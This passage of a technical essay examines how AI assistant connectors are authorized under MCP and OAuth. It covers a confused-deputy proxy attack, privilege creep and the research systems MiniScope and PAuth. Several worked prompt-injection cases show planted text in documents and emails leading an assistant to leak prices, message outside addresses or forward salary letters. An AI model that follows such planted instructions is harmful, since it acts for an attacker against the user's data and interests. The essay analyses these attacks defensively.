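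4. The calendar service finds the cookie, skips the consent screen and sends a code to the proxy.
5. The proxy exchanges that code for a calendar token. It then creates an authorization code of its own for the attacker's client and sends it to his address.
6. The attacker exchanges this code for an access token at the proxy and can now use the calendar as if he were the user.

A user agreed to let one assistant use her calendar through a proxy. The calendar service could identify only the proxy, so it applied her consent to every client connecting through the proxy.

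To prevent this, the proxy must keep its own record of the clients each user has approved and check it before contacting the calendar service. For a new client, it must show a page with the client's name, the scopes it wants and the address that will receive the code. The guide also forbids the proxy from setting its tracking cookie until the user has approved that page, because a crafted request could otherwise skip it.

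In July 2026, the Model Context Protocol's maintainers deprecated automatic registration, one of the four conditions the attack needs (*The 2026-07-28 Specification*, 2026). Under its replacement, set out in the protocol's November 2025 edition, a client uses a web address as its identity and publishes its name and return addresses there. This ties a client to a domain, but an attacker can own a domain too, so a proxy that accepts unknown clients still needs consent for each one. The scheme also can't establish which program on the user's computer is waiting for the code, so malicious software there could pose as a well-known assistant.

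This attack differs from an injection in almost every practical respect.

| | Attack on the proxy | Assistant misled by planted text |
|---|---|---|
| The deputy | The proxy server | The assistant and its connector |
| What the attacker supplies | A registered client and a link | Text that the assistant reads |
| What the attacker gains | An access token of his own | Actions by the user's connector |
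| Did the user approve the client? | No | Yes |
| Does a language model take part? | No | Yes |
| Does consent for each client stop it? | Yes | No |

A vendor can follow every instruction in the Model Context Protocol's section on confused deputies and still sell a connector that a stranger can manipulate by sending an email.

### Platforms that hold tokens for many agents

Similar mistakes about whose consent applies to whom occur on platforms that manage tokens for other developers. Luo, Wang and colleagues described attacks on several of these platforms in *Back to the Future*, presented at the Black Hat security conference in 2025. A developer who builds an agent often doesn't want to handle OAuth, so a platform such as Microsoft's Copilot Studio runs a token manager that obtains and stores the tokens. The agent keeps only a connection ID, which isn't secret. Each connection is supposed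 to belong to one tool, one agent and one user. To call the tool, the agent sends the ID with a key that identifies its developer. The token manager then either returns the token or makes the call itself.

In ordinary OAuth, the same program sends the user's browser to the authorization server and handles its return, so it can check that the same person came back. With a token manager, the agent identifies the user, but the token manager receives the reply. The OAuth standards don't cover this split, so each vendor worked out its own arrangement, and attacks that the standards had dealt with years earlier became possible again.

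Luo and colleagues describe a confused deputy attack for each part of a connection. A malicious agent can target an honest agent, a malicious tool an honest tool, and a malicious user another user of the same agent. The attacker may gain control of the victim's tool account without the victim's explicit consent. They also list session fixation. In its usual form, an attacker begins connecting an account and sends someone else the link to complete it. If that person approves the request and the platform stores their token under the attacker's connection, the attacker can use their account.

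The same split can arise in MCP when one server holds tokens for several tools. Luo and colleagues pointed to a draft proposal under which such a server sends the user to a web page to authorize a tool behind it. The maintainers adopted the proposal in the November 2025 edition, according to the Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2025), so servers that use this method now also need to check who completes the authorization.

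In work presented the year before, Luo and colleagues had found such flaws in 24 major platforms, including voice assistants and workflow tools, where attackers could cause the wrong account to be linked. Like the attack on the proxy, these flaws lie in how accounts are connected. Developers can fix them with ordinary code that checks that the tool, agent and user belong together, but no such fix exists for an assistant that misreads an email.

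### Starting small and asking for more

The June 2025 edition had no procedure for choosing scopes. The November edition added one, and the July edition keeps most of it. When a client first contacts a server without a token, the server refuses the request and should list the scopes the client needs. The client then requests those scopes. If the refusal doesn't list any, the client requests every scope in the server's published list.

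The server's published list of scopes should contain only those its basic functions require. If a developer lists every scope the server supports, each client that falls back on the list will request all of them. The November text of the Model Context Protocol explains that the fallback exists because general-purpose clients rarely have enough information about a service to choose among its scopes. It leaves the choice to the authorization server and the user, who may not have much more information about the scopes than the client has.

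The security guide's reason for small grants is that a thief might find a token in a leaked log or a computer's memory. A small grant limits what an attacker can do with a stolen token, and it limits an injected call in the same way.

Suppose a user asks her assistant to correct a date in a contract, and the connector's token allows only reading files.

1. The client sends the call that would change the file, along with its token.
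2. The server confirms that the token is valid and meant for it, but finds that its scope doesn't cover writing. It returns the status code 403, the error "insufficient_scope" and the name of the missing scope, "files:write".
3. The client adds "files:write" to the scopes it requested earlier and opens the user's browser at the authorization server with the combined list.
4. The user reads the consent screen and approves.
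5. The client receives a code and exchanges it for a new token that allows reading and writing.
6. The client sends the original call again with the new token, and the server corrects the date.

If the request keeps failing, the client should give up after a few attempts. The guide also advises it to remember which scopes the user has refused, so that it doesn't keep asking for them.

The server should request everything the operation needs at once, to spare the user repeated prompts. The guide also recommends adding related scopes that "commonly work together" and permits adding scopes the client may need soon. Elsewhere, it lists bundling unrelated privileges to avoid later prompts as a common mistake. The server's developer has to decide what counts as related, so correcting one date could lead to a request for permission to edit, move and share files.

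### An injected call that passes every check

A week after correcting the date, the user asks the assistant to summarize a supplier's proposal, which is in a folder she shares with the supplier. The connector still has permission to write files. The proposal contains a paragraph instructing the assistant to look up the highest price her company will pay and save it as a note in the shared folder. The assistant follows the instruction, and the server receives a call to create the note.

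| Rule | Question | Answer for this call |
|---|---|---|
| Issuer check | Did the expected authorization server issue the code behind the token? | Yes |
| Audience | Is the token meant for this server? | Yes |
| No passthrough | Does the server use its own token with the storage service? | Yes |
| Consent for each client | Has the user approved this assistant? | Yes |
| Scope | Does the token allow writing files? | Yes |

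The server creates the note and the supplier reads the price. All the software followed the rules, but none of the rules concerns whether the user wanted the note. *MCP's Auth Hardening*, by the security vendor Tigera, says that all six authorization changes in the July edition secure the exchange between one client and one authorization server. Tigera has products to sell, but its description matches the maintainers' own list of changes.

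The maintainers plan to finish a specification for tokens that work only for a client that can prove it holds a particular secret key. A thief who copied such a token could not use it without the key. This would not help here either, because the connector has the key and would use it for the injected call as it would for any other.

A more promising idea on the roadmap is to give sub-agents, which an assistant starts to handle part of a job, less authority than the assistant itself. If the sub-agent that read the proposal could open only that file, the planted paragraph could not make it look up the price or write a note. The assistant would still have to treat the sub-agent's summary as untrusted, because it could contain the attacker's instructions.

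The July edition also removes protocol sessions, according to the Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026). In earlier editions, a server could give each session an identifier, which the client had to send with every later request, and the server could have used that identifier for a session lock. A server that needs to remember something between calls now creates a handle, such as a shopping basket number, and the model passes it back in a tool call. If a server tied a repository lock to such a handle, planted text could lead the assistant to request a new handle and start again without the lock. Checking who owns the handle would not help, because both handles would belong to the same user. This strengthens the case for enforcing the lock in the client, which can detect when a conversation begins.

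### Whom a scope prompt serves

If the user had never asked for the date correction, the connector would have no write permission, and the server would refuse the call to create the note. The client would then open a consent screen requesting permission for the assistant to change files. Because she would have asked only for a summary, she would have good reason to refuse. In this case the prompt would protect her if she read it and thought about what she had asked for.

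But she might have asked the assistant to read the proposal and update a comparison spreadsheet. She would then expect a request for write access and would probably approve it. Under the protocol, the client then retries the call that failed. If the call to create the note came first, her approval carries out the attacker's instruction. The assistant then uses the same permission to update the spreadsheet, so she sees only one prompt and the finished spreadsheet.

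The consent screen is genuine, so the usual advice about suspicious screens doesn't help the user. It comes from the real authorization server and names the assistant she uses. It describes a kind of access, such as changing files, and the protocol's steps for requesting more scopes don't include showing her the call that failed. The MCP server can send the client a description of the error, but the example in the specification mentions only that the operation needs permission to write files. The assistant might also explain the request in its own words, but the planted text it has read may lead it to give a reassuring reason.

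Scope prompts also protect less because each appears only the first time a scope is used. Users see them less often than approvals for individual calls, so they may read them with more care. But if an attacker's text arrives after a legitimate edit, the user has already granted the scope and no prompt appears.

MCP has another kind of prompt that could give the user more information. While handling a call, a server can ask her a question through the client, which then sends the call again with her answer. The Model Context Protocol's *The 2026-07-28 MCP Specification Release Candidate* (2026) gives the example "Delete 3 files?" In the announcement of the final edition, Inian Parameshwaran of Supabase, a database company, says this will let its tools ask users to confirm the cost of a new project or a query that would delete data. A document server could similarly ask, "Create a note in a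 folder shared with your supplier?" This would give her a fair chance of catching the attack even when she expected the assistant to write something.

Since July 2026, a server may ask such questions only while it is handling a request from the client. The maintainers say every question therefore traces back to something that users "(or their agent) started". In a prompt injection attack, the agent does start the call, but on an attacker's instructions. The rule prevents a server from interrupting the user for no reason, but it doesn't ensure that the question concerns her own task.

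Clients can improve on the minimum. The specification recommends requesting the extra scope but also allows a client to handle the error in other appropriate ways. A client could show the blocked call beside the user's original request before it opens the browser. It could also pause after she approves the scope and ask again before it retries the call. Asking again would separate permission to write files in general from permission to write this note, but it would require an extra click the first time the assistant needs a scope.

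None of this works if nobody is there to read the prompt. According to the roadmap, MCP authorization "assumes a person with a browser at consent time", but a growing number of agents run in the cloud while their users are away. If such an agent lacks a scope, injected calls that need it fail, but so do legitimate ones. The people who set up the agent therefore have a reason to approve broad scopes in advance. Companies can also arrange access centrally through an extension described on the Model Context Protocol blog as "zero-touch OAuth", which connects employees to their servers when they first log in. An administrator then decides what the connector may reach before any employee has given the assistant a task.

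## How connector access grows after approval

Users and administrators approve a connector as it exists at the time, but its access can grow afterwards in three ways. The vendor can add tools that use permissions the token already has. The connector can request more scopes and keep the old ones. The token can also stay valid after the user finishes the task they set up the connector for, leaving the assistant with permissions it no longer needs.

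PromptArmor's *Claude and ChatGPT Connectors Change Every 9 Minutes* follows 2,517 connectors from mid-May to the end of June 2026. In that time, 931 of them (37 per cent) changed, and vendors added 1,686 tools to connectors already available. PromptArmor advertises its connector-monitoring service on the same page, so it has a commercial interest in making change look frequent.

### What PromptArmor counted

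The total mixes changes to a connector's authority with edits to its wording.

| Change | Count | What it affects |
|---|---|---|
| Tools added to existing connectors | 1,686 | What the assistant can do with the token it has |
| Tool descriptions rewritten | 1,127 | When the model chooses a tool |
| Tools with different inputs | 664 | What information the model sends |
| Connectors that began adding instructions to the model's context | 283 | How the model behaves, possibly outside the connector too |
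| New scopes requested | 86 | What the token permits, once the user consents |
| Connectors with new network addresses | 50 | Where the data goes, and perhaps which tools are on offer |
| Read-only connectors that gained tools for making changes | 21 | Whether the assistant can change anything through the connector |
| Tools relabelled from read-only to writing | 12 | The tool itself, or only its label |
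| Connectors that gained a new kind of interface | 8 | Where the user can see results and take actions |

Of these, only a new scope directly widens what the token permits. A new tool works within the token's existing permissions, so adding one leaves them unchanged, just as hiding one in GitHub's server does.

The "nine minutes" in the title is the average time between changes across all connectors combined, or about one change per connector every sixteen days. At that rate there would be about 6,700 changes in six weeks, but the counts in the table add up to 3,937. PromptArmor doesn't explain the gap, which may come from kinds of change missing from its list, such as tools that vendors removed. The changes are also spread very unevenly, with 310 in Datadog's connectors and none in 63 per cent of all connectors.

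PromptArmor also reports that ChatGPT's catalogue grew from 7,148 tools to 20,214. Existing connectors gained only 1,686 tools across both assistants, so most of that increase came from connectors new to the catalogue rather than from growth after approval.

### Dropbox in six weeks

Dropbox is one of the connectors that changed most.

| Dropbox connector | Start of study | End of study |
|---|---|---|
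| Tools | 8 | 24 |
| Tools that can write | 3 | 10 |
| Tools marked destructive | 0 | 4 |
| Scopes | 0 | 8 |
| Adds instructions to the model's context | No | Yes |

OpenAI labels actions "destructive" if they can delete or overwrite something. Suppose a user connected Dropbox in mid-May, and in late June the assistant reads a shared document with planted instructions to overwrite her files. The connector had no destructive tools in May but has four by late June. If one of them can overwrite her files and her original token already allowed overwriting, the attack needs no new consent from her, and only the assistant's own approval settings could still stop it. If her token didn't allow overwriting, Dropbox should refuse the call until she approves more access.

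The Dropbox connector's rise from zero scopes to eight is harder to interpret. It already had three tools that could write, which would hardly have worked without any permission. More likely, the connector listed no scopes at first and Dropbox applied a default set, as OAuth allows. Some of the eight scopes may therefore describe access users had already given. The same caution applies to Slack, which went from one scope to 34. Slack, Dropbox and the finance company Brex, which added 16, would together account for 57 of the 86 new scopes if PromptArmor counted them all the same way.

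PromptArmor records 87 changes for Dropbox, but the net gain in tools and scopes accounts for only 24 of them. Many of the others were presumably edits to descriptions and inputs. These edits don't give the token new permissions, but they can change how the assistant uses its existing ones. For example, Aleph's connector now instructs the assistant to call a feedback tool whenever another tool returns wrong or incomplete results. PromptArmor points out that the feedback could include sensitive data the user was working with, and that data could reach the vendor without any change in scopes.

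### How Google adds new scopes to old ones

When a connector needs another scope, Google advises developers to request it at the moment of use, a practice it calls incremental authorization. For example, an application that can save events to a calendar should request calendar access only after the user presses "Add to Calendar".

According to Google's *Using OAuth 2.0 for Web Server Applications*, a developer can set the "include_granted_scopes" parameter to true in an authorization request. If the user approves the request, the new access token also covers every scope she granted the application earlier. Suppose she lets an assistant read her calendar in March, her files in April and her mail in May. The token issued in May covers all three, even if she hasn't asked about her calendar since March.

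The parameter is optional, but the sample code in Google's *How to handle granular permissions* turns it on and recommends it as a best practice. A developer could instead keep three tokens and pick the right one for each call. That is more work, but the assistant could then answer a question about the calendar without holding a token for the mailbox.

Other designs combine grants in a similar way. An early draft at the IETF, which publishes internet standards, said that authorization servers should include earlier scopes when an application sets this parameter. *OAuth 2.0 Incremental Authorization* (Denniss, 2020) describes how applications that can't keep a credential secret can send their existing refresh token with the new authorization code and receive tokens that cover both grants. That draft has expired, but MCP clients also add a missing scope to the ones they requested before.

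Incremental authorization helps because the assistant can't read the user's mailbox until she first wants help with her mail. But the procedure doesn't revoke her permission to read it when she has finished.

### Permissions left over after their last use

Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026) call this problem privilege creep in *CreepScope*, meaning that a permission stays usable after the last step that legitimately needed it. An example is the connector that could still write files a week after it corrected a date in a contract.

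They measure it by counting the permissions an assistant holds at each step but doesn't need for that step, then adding up the counts. Their simplest example has three steps: read an object, update a configuration and send a message.

| Policy | Read | Configure | Send | Unneeded permissions, added up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grant everything the task needs at the start | All three | All three | All three | 2 + 2 + 2 = 6 |
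| Grant each permission when needed, and keep it | Read | Read, configure | All three | 0 + 1 + 2 = 3 |
| Grant each permission for one step only | Read | Configure | Send | 0 |

The second policy works like incremental authorization. It avoids granting permissions too early, but permissions left over from earlier steps accumulate. If each of *n* steps needs one new permission, the leftover permissions, counted at every step, total *n*(*n* − 1)/2. The total is 45 for a ten-step job and 190 for a twenty-step job, so doubling the length of a job roughly quadruples the exposure.

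Yu and colleagues wrote 12 workflows of four to seven steps, covering storage, communication and cloud operations. They replayed each one under four policies, with and without an attack, for a total of 96 runs. The runs did not use a language model. The averages without an attack were as follows.

| Policy | Unneeded permissions, added up over the steps | Part left over after last use | Permissions still held at the end |
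|---|---|---|---|
| Full access | 117.33 | 13 | 22.33 |
| Everything the task needs, from the start | 26 | 13 | 5.5 |
| Each when needed, then kept | 13 | 13 | 5.5 |
| Each for one step only | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Limiting full access to the task's own permissions removes most of the excess, but only expiry removes the 13 left over after use. These numbers follow from how the researchers built the workflows, so they illustrate what the measure can distinguish but aren't estimates of how much excess real connectors have.

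A second experiment put Qwen2 7B, a small and now old language model, in a simulated mailbox. The model had to read a message, draft a reply, send it and archive the original. In 12 of the 24 runs, a delivery receipt arrived after the reply was sent, with planted text asking for a second message to an outside address. The model tried to send that message in all 12 runs. The three policies that kept the sending permission allowed it in all nine of their runs, and the one-step policy blocked it in all three of its runs. The model completed the required work in every run.

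The experiment tested one attack on one model in one workflow, and the three repeats of each condition produced identical sequences of actions. The one-step policy also had an advantage that no real connector has, because the researchers specified which permission each step needed. They present it as an upper limit on what expiry can achieve.

Expiry also protects only against instructions that arrive after the last legitimate use of a permission. If the planted text had been in the original message, the model could have sent the reply to the wrong person while it still had permission to send. The researchers' software mostly checks an action's name rather than its details, so it could have missed a changed recipient.

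A system can authorize each call correctly and still leave the assistant with far too much authority between calls. In the replay, all four policies allowed every step the task required, so a log of those calls would look the same under each. The policies differ in what a misled assistant could have done next. An auditor therefore needs to know which permissions were active at each step as well as which calls the service accepted.

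### How much applications request at the start

A vendor's new tool works with an old token only if that token already permits more than the old tools needed. Studies of ordinary applications suggest that such excess access is common. In *OAuthHub*, Li, Tian and Jin examined 62 applications from Google's Workspace marketplace and judged that 50 of them (81 per cent) requested more access than their tasks required. They inferred each application's needs from its description, so some of the 50 may have needed the extra access for tasks their descriptions omitted.

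Developers often can't request narrower access. Uber wants flight times from confirmation emails to offer rides, but Gmail has no scope limited to those emails, so Uber requests access to all mail. The access also lasts longer than most applications need. Li and colleagues found that 7 of the 62 applications needed data only at installation, 36 only when the user did something, and 19 at scheduled times.

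*Lost in Permissions* (Longo, Verna and colleagues, 2026) examines applications that connect to Microsoft 365. The researchers found more than 8,000 but could obtain both a description and a list of permissions for only 1,069, which requested between 1 and 32 permissions each. Some Microsoft permissions let an application act for one signed-in user, while others work across a whole organization with no user present. Vacation Tracker, which manages time off, had an organization-wide permission to change every employee's calendar. The project management tool monday.com requested permission to change how everyone in the organization signs in.

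Longo and colleagues grouped the applications by purpose and ran three algorithms on each group to detect unusual permission requests. All three flagged the same 139 applications, or 13 per cent. That figure doesn't measure excessive access, because the algorithms look for rare permissions, and an application can be unusual for requesting limited access. The algorithms flagged Brochesia, a support tool, for requesting only permissions limited to particular teams. They didn't flag two notification tools that requested permission to read Teams conversations, because many similar tools request the same access. The researchers also inspected eight flagged applications by hand and say that six had permissions that were hard to justify, but their descriptions of the individual cases support only about four.

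Neither study covers AI connectors or follows applications over time, but they show how much unused permission could already be available to a new tool.

Li and colleagues propose putting a filter, OAuthHub, on the user's own phone or computer. It gets the data from Google with an ordinary token and passes on only what the application has declared it needs. For Uber, it would find messages about flights in the user's mail and send only the dates. The developer also has to declare when the application needs data. The user can then allow a single use, set an expiry time such as 24 hours, or revoke access for several services in one place. If a developer changes the declaration, the user has to authorize it again.

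In a survey of about 100 people, the share who said they would probably refuse Zoom's calendar request fell from 42.5 to 12 per cent when they saw the filtered version. The filter would suit a connector with one fixed job. A declaration for a general assistant is much harder to write in advance, and a broad one would let most of the mailbox through. The filter also doesn't work while the user's device is off, which rules out some overnight tasks. Text planted in the data it passes on would still reach the model.

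### Expiry, revocation and renewed consent

Without such a filter, users have to rely on what the services offer. Users have the least to do when access expires slowly, but they also get the least protection. Li and colleagues report that most providers end an application's access only after six months without use, and that a few never do. A connector used every week would never reach that limit, and it can keep renewing its short-lived access tokens.

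Google has some stricter limits. Refresh tokens for most applications still in testing expire after seven days. Companies that use Google's cloud platform can also require people to sign in again after one to 24 hours, including in outside applications that use the platform's scope. If five connectors each required a daily sign-in, the user would have to sign in 25 times in a working week and would probably stop reading the screens. Google warns that long-running jobs fail under this policy when nobody is there to sign in. The policy gives an attacker less time, but a new sign-in can restore the same scopes, so it doesn't narrow what the connector can reach.

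Revocation takes away the connector's access, but the user has to remember the connector and find the right settings page at each service. Li and colleagues note that most people don't have time for this. Revocation can also remove more access than intended. In a forum thread, *Multiple OAuth clients in the same Google Cloud project*, a developer reports that revoking one of his product's two tokens also disabled the other. According to a reply, which isn't official documentation, Google ties tokens to the user's grant for the whole project. The developer fixed this by splitting his product into two projects. A vendor that wanted to give up mail access after each task but keep calendar access might have to do the same.

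Renewed consent at least gives the user a choice about new scopes. Google lets people accept some of the requested scopes and refuse others, and Google (2025) tells developers that their applications must handle partial approval. GMass, which makes a Gmail tool, complains in *OAuth incremental authorization is useless* that Google lists all the earlier scopes again with each new request, which may frighten users into refusing. The vendor may lose users this way, but the full list is useful to people who may have forgotten what they approved months ago.

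When a connector adds tools under an existing token, the user sees no new consent screen. PromptArmor says that connector changes rarely trigger a notification or a new request for consent. Asking about every change would be tiresome, because at the rates in its study, a user with ten average connectors would see between 16 and 27 prompts in six weeks, many of them about rewording. Asking only about new scopes, tools relabelled as write tools, and read-only connectors that gain the ability to make changes would produce about one prompt every twelve weeks. Including the 196 new tools that OpenAI marks as destructive would raise this to slightly more than one every six weeks.

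Users could probably manage that many prompts, although a single one from Slack might list 33 new scopes. Rewritten descriptions and injected instructions would still take effect without anyone's consent, so a company worried about them would need a person or program to read them.

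## Granting authority for one task: MiniScope and PAuth

Expiry and revocation remove a permission after the task that needed it. Per-task authorization instead allows the assistant to do only what the user's current request requires. Two research systems take this approach. MiniScope finds a small set of OAuth scopes that covers the request, while PAuth also checks the arguments of each call, such as the recipient and the amount.

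### Offering a tool and authorizing a call

Developers usually build assistants with agent frameworks, libraries that pass the model's tool calls to the tools. In a June audit, *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization*, Mellafe Zuvic (2026) examined the public code of three frameworks: LangChain with its companion LangGraph, LlamaIndex, and the Stripe Agent Toolkit, which connects agents to the payment company Stripe. By default, none of the three uses ordinary code to check the values in a call against a policy before the call takes effect and refuse the call if the check fails.

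LangChain looks up the tool by name, usually checks that the arguments have the right form, and runs it. LlamaIndex checks that a tool of that name exists, then passes on the model's arguments. Developers who want human approval in either have to build it in themselves. Stripe's toolkit has a list of allowed actions and a key with restricted permissions. Within those limits, it forwards whatever amount, currency or customer the model supplies.

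Mellafe Zuvic calls these controls capability gating, because they limit which tools the model can choose from. Per-call authorization determines whether a specific call, with its specific values, may go ahead. A format check can reject a malformed account number, but it can't distinguish the merchant's account from an attacker's.

He demonstrated the gap with real LangChain tools connected to a mock shop. A prepared model output contained a call to change the shop's payout account to the attacker's, and LangChain's default path made the change. ScopeGate, a checker he wrote, refused the same call because the account wasn't on a list of verified accounts. ScopeGate also requires the tool to appear in its policy, caps payments, and can require a key that protects against repeated calls. It blocked all 48 prepared evasions and all 29 unauthorized calls from an attacking model that could read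 the reason for each refusal and try again. An earlier version accepted "not a number" as a payment amount because a simple comparison with the cap doesn't catch it.

The audit covers defaults in public code, and Mellafe Zuvic doesn't claim they are vulnerabilities in the formal sense. A general-purpose library can't determine which payout accounts belong to a merchant, so someone has to supply the policy. ScopeGate relies on an operator to list the permitted values in advance. That works for a shop with one bank account, but nobody can list in advance everyone a user may ask her assistant to email.

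### How MiniScope chooses scopes

*MiniScope* (Zhu, Tseng and colleagues, 2025) builds its policy from services' published lists of the API methods that each OAuth scope permits. An API method is a single operation that a service offers to programs, such as listing messages.

MiniScope first arranges a service's scopes in a hierarchy. A scope goes above another if it permits every method the other permits, plus others. If several scopes qualify as the parent, MiniScope picks the one that permits the fewest methods. Scopes that permit identical methods share a position in the hierarchy.

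MiniScope's ranking doesn't always match the scopes' names. Google Calendar has a general scope for events and another for events on calendars the user owns. The second covers fewer calendars, but MiniScope ranks it as broader because it permits all the methods of the first plus some that only an owner needs. MiniScope counts the methods a scope permits but doesn't measure how much data an assistant can use them on.

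When the user makes a request, the assistant writes a plan of the tool calls it expects to make. MiniScope then solves an integer linear program, an optimization problem whose variables are whole numbers:

```
variables:   x(v) = 1 if scope v is selected, and 0 if not
minimize:    the sum of cost(v) × x(v) over all scopes v
subject to:  for each call in the plan, at least one selected scope
             permits the call or lies above a scope that does
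```

MiniScope weights each scope by the number of methods it permits. If the user has already granted some scopes, MiniScope fixes their variables at 1 and looks for the additional scopes with the lowest total weight. It solves the problem separately for each service.

Picking the narrowest scope for each call would be simpler but can give a worse result when scopes overlap. In Google Calendar, 24 of the 37 methods are available through more than one branch of the scope hierarchy.

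Adding up the costs of scopes can also make the program select a broader grant than necessary. Suppose scope A permits methods 1, 2 and 3, scope B permits 2, 3 and 4, and scope C permits all of 1 to 5. If a plan needs methods 1 and 4, A and B together cost 6, because the sum counts methods 2 and 3 twice, while C costs 5. The program selects C, although A and B together permit only four different methods. Zhu and colleagues allow developers to substitute another cost function, and counting each method once would fix this example, but it would not settle whether a task has a single smallest grant.

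### What the user approves, and how MiniScope enforces it

The assistant starts with no permissions. If the plan needs any, MiniScope shows the user the service's description of each scope and offers four choices: "Always allow", "Allow this session", "Allow once" and "Don't allow". Session permissions expire when the session ends. "Always allow" keeps the permission for later sessions, so choosing it every time leads to privilege creep.

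MiniScope holds the user's real credentials and gives the assistant a separate session token to attach to every call. MiniScope adds the real credential and forwards the call to the service only if the session's permissions cover it. The assistant therefore can't use the credential to contact the service directly, as a coding assistant might with a GitHub token stored on the user's computer. The real credential may still be broad, so the limit on the assistant's access depends on MiniScope's check.

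Zhu and colleagues give the example of a user who asks an assistant to reply to an email about next week's event. The assistant gets permission to read her email. The email contains an instruction to delete it after replying, and the assistant adds the deletion to its next plan. MiniScope then asks the user for full access to Gmail, including deletion. She asked only for a reply, so she has reason to refuse.

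### MiniScope on ten applications

The researchers tested MiniScope with Gmail, Google Calendar, Google Drive, Google Storage, Slack, Dropbox, Outlook, Outlook Calendar, Notion and Zoom, which each have 32 to 247 methods. A language model wrote the requests. They compared MiniScope with an assistant with no enforcement, one that asks the user about each method separately, and one in which a language model chooses the scopes.

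GPT 5 chose scopes that permitted on average 3 to 12 per cent more methods than MiniScope's, depending on the kind of request. Llama-3.1-70B's choices permitted 44 to 94 per cent more. The models did worst on services with deep hierarchies, such as Google Calendar. MiniScope scores perfectly on this measure by definition, because the researchers counted departures from its solution.

| Requests | No enforcement | MiniScope | Language model chooses scopes |
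|---|---|---|---|
| One application, one method | 2.92 s | 3.04 s | 6.49 s |
| One application, several methods | 4.42 s | 4.54 s | 10.20 s |
| Several applications | 4.91 s | 5.23 s | 20.50 s |

Zhu and colleagues report an overhead of 1 to 6 per cent for MiniScope, but the averages in the table give about 3 to 6.5 per cent. These figures exclude the time the user takes to answer a prompt, which would often be longer than everything else.

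To estimate how often that happens, the researchers simulated three months of Gmail use. The simulated users had to confirm between 18 and 60 per cent of requests, depending on how cautious they were. One of them, a language model told to consider security, got a quarter as many prompts as it did when approving each method separately.

None of these experiments included an attack on the assistant. The security claim rests on the design, which lets only calls within the granted permissions reach a service. Zhu and colleagues exclude attacks that stay within those permissions, such as using the same sending tool with a different recipient.

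They also ran their solver on real connectors and found six in ChatGPT and Claude that requested more access than their tools needed. For instance, ChatGPT's Gmail connector requested scopes covering 50 methods when 32 would have been enough for the read-only tools it then offered.

### PAuth: checking the arguments too

In *Beyond OAuth*, Sharma, Jiang and colleagues (2026) argue that no choice of scopes can prevent a change to a transfer's recipient or amount. A scope names a kind of operation, such as a transfer, while a request like "transfer $100 to Bob" specifies one operation with its arguments. Narrower scopes don't help much, because a bank would need a separate one for every combination of recipient and amount. Some values also don't exist yet when the user consents. If she asks to pay a quarter of her Citi card balance from her Chase account, the amount depends on a figure that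 Citi will supply later.

An OAuth extension called Rich Authorization Requests can carry exact values, but those values must be known when the user consents. In a task with several steps, the user would have to approve each call as its values became known.

PAuth treats the request itself as the authorization. Suppose the user writes, "If the balance of my Citi card is over $1,000, pay a quarter of it from my Chase account." She signs the text, and both banks receive it. For the payment, PAuth then works as follows:

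1. Chase's own language model translates the request into a short program. The model sees only the request and descriptions of the available tools, and it must use a restricted form of Python. If the program still breaks those restrictions after two retries, Chase authorizes nothing for this task.
2. Ordinary code extracts the parts of the program that determine the transfer. Sharma and colleagues call the result a slice. Here it contains the recipient (Citi), the amount (the Citi balance divided by four) and the condition (a balance over $1,000).
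3. The assistant asks Citi for the balance. Citi returns $1,200 in an envelope, a signed record that pairs the value with the computation that produced it.
4. The assistant asks Chase to transfer $300 to Citi and attaches the envelope. Chase verifies Citi's signature, confirms that 1,200 is more than 1,000, divides it by four, and compares the result and the recipient with the call.

If planted text leads the assistant to request $301, or to send $300 to John, the call doesn't match the slice. Chase then asks the user to confirm that exact transfer. Even an attacker with complete control of the assistant can't justify a larger payment by inventing a larger balance, because he can't forge Citi's signature.

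As Sharma and colleagues describe it, the check compares values and conditions but doesn't count calls. A misled assistant could therefore make the same permitted payment twice unless the bank had its own protection, such as the key for repeated calls that ScopeGate can require.

### AuthBench and requests that leave something out

To test PAuth, Sharma and colleagues built AuthBench, a set of 100 tasks in banking, Slack, travel, office work and shopping. Most come from AgentDojo, a widely used set of tests for prompt injection. The researchers ran each task's legitimate calls, then tried a total of 634 wrong calls that changed a recipient or an amount, used a tool the task didn't need, or skipped a condition such as a spending limit.

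| Wording of the requests | Tasks completed without a prompt | Wrong calls stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 71 of 100 | 634 of 634 |
| Rewritten to be explicit | 100 of 100 | 634 of 634 |

The results were the same on OpenClaw, a separate agent program in which each group of tools ran as its own server. "Stopped" means the service prompts the user, so if a legitimate call fails the check, she has to answer the prompt but can still complete the task.

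With the original wordings, 29 tasks led to such prompts. The researchers count these prompts as correct because the requests left out values that the services needed, but the user may see them as false denials. One request was to invite a new colleague to Slack and add her to the necessary channels, using details in a message from Bob to Alice. The rewritten version gives the colleague's name, her email address and two channels. To write it, the user would have to find the message, which is part of what the assistant was asked to do.

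The perfect score on wrong calls is also limited, because the researchers designed each of those calls to depart from the request. The test shows that PAuth's comparison works on the kinds of departure they tried, but it doesn't measure harm from calls that fit the request.

### What services would have to change

MiniScope works without the services' participation because it needs only public documentation about scopes and to sit between the assistant and the services. Under PAuth, each service must run a language model for every task, keep a signing key, exchange public keys with the other services and check envelopes. The researchers packaged these functions as an add-on for MCP servers that leaves existing tools unchanged. In the tests, the translation cost between $0.002 and $0.038 per task, depending on the model, and each service has to pay for its own.

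Services can adopt PAuth one at a time, but it protects only those that do. For the others, Sharma and colleagues suggest a trusted proxy that holds the OAuth tokens and performs the checks. The service would still receive an ordinary token, and the user would depend on the proxy much as she depends on MiniScope.

PAuth also reveals the request to the services, because a service can't check a call against a request it hasn't seen. In the MCP version, an intermediary program sends the text of the request to every connected server. The operator of a user's recipe connector would therefore see her request about a credit card payment, unless the program first worked out which services the task involved.

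### One invoice through both systems

Suppose a user asks her assistant, "Send the latest invoice from this supplier to accounting," and gives both email addresses. The invoice contains planted instructions to send a copy to an outside "archive" address, forward any salary letters there too, and then delete the email.

With MiniScope, the assistant plans to search the mailbox, read the invoice and forward it. The solver would probably select "gmail.readonly" and "gmail.send", because "gmail.modify" permits many more methods. The user approves both scopes for the session.

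With PAuth, her mail service derives slices from the request. In simplified form, the one for sending the invoice might be:

```
let found   = mail.search(from = SUPPLIER, subject = "invoice")
let invoice = newest message in found
mail.forward(message = invoice.id, to = ACCOUNTING)
```

| Call | MiniScope | PAuth |
|---|---|---|
| Search for the supplier's invoices | Permits | Permits |
| Forward the newest one to accounting | Permits | Permits |
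| Forward it to the "archive" address | Permits | Asks the user |
| Search for salary letters | Permits | Asks the user |
| Forward the salary letters | Permits | Asks the user |
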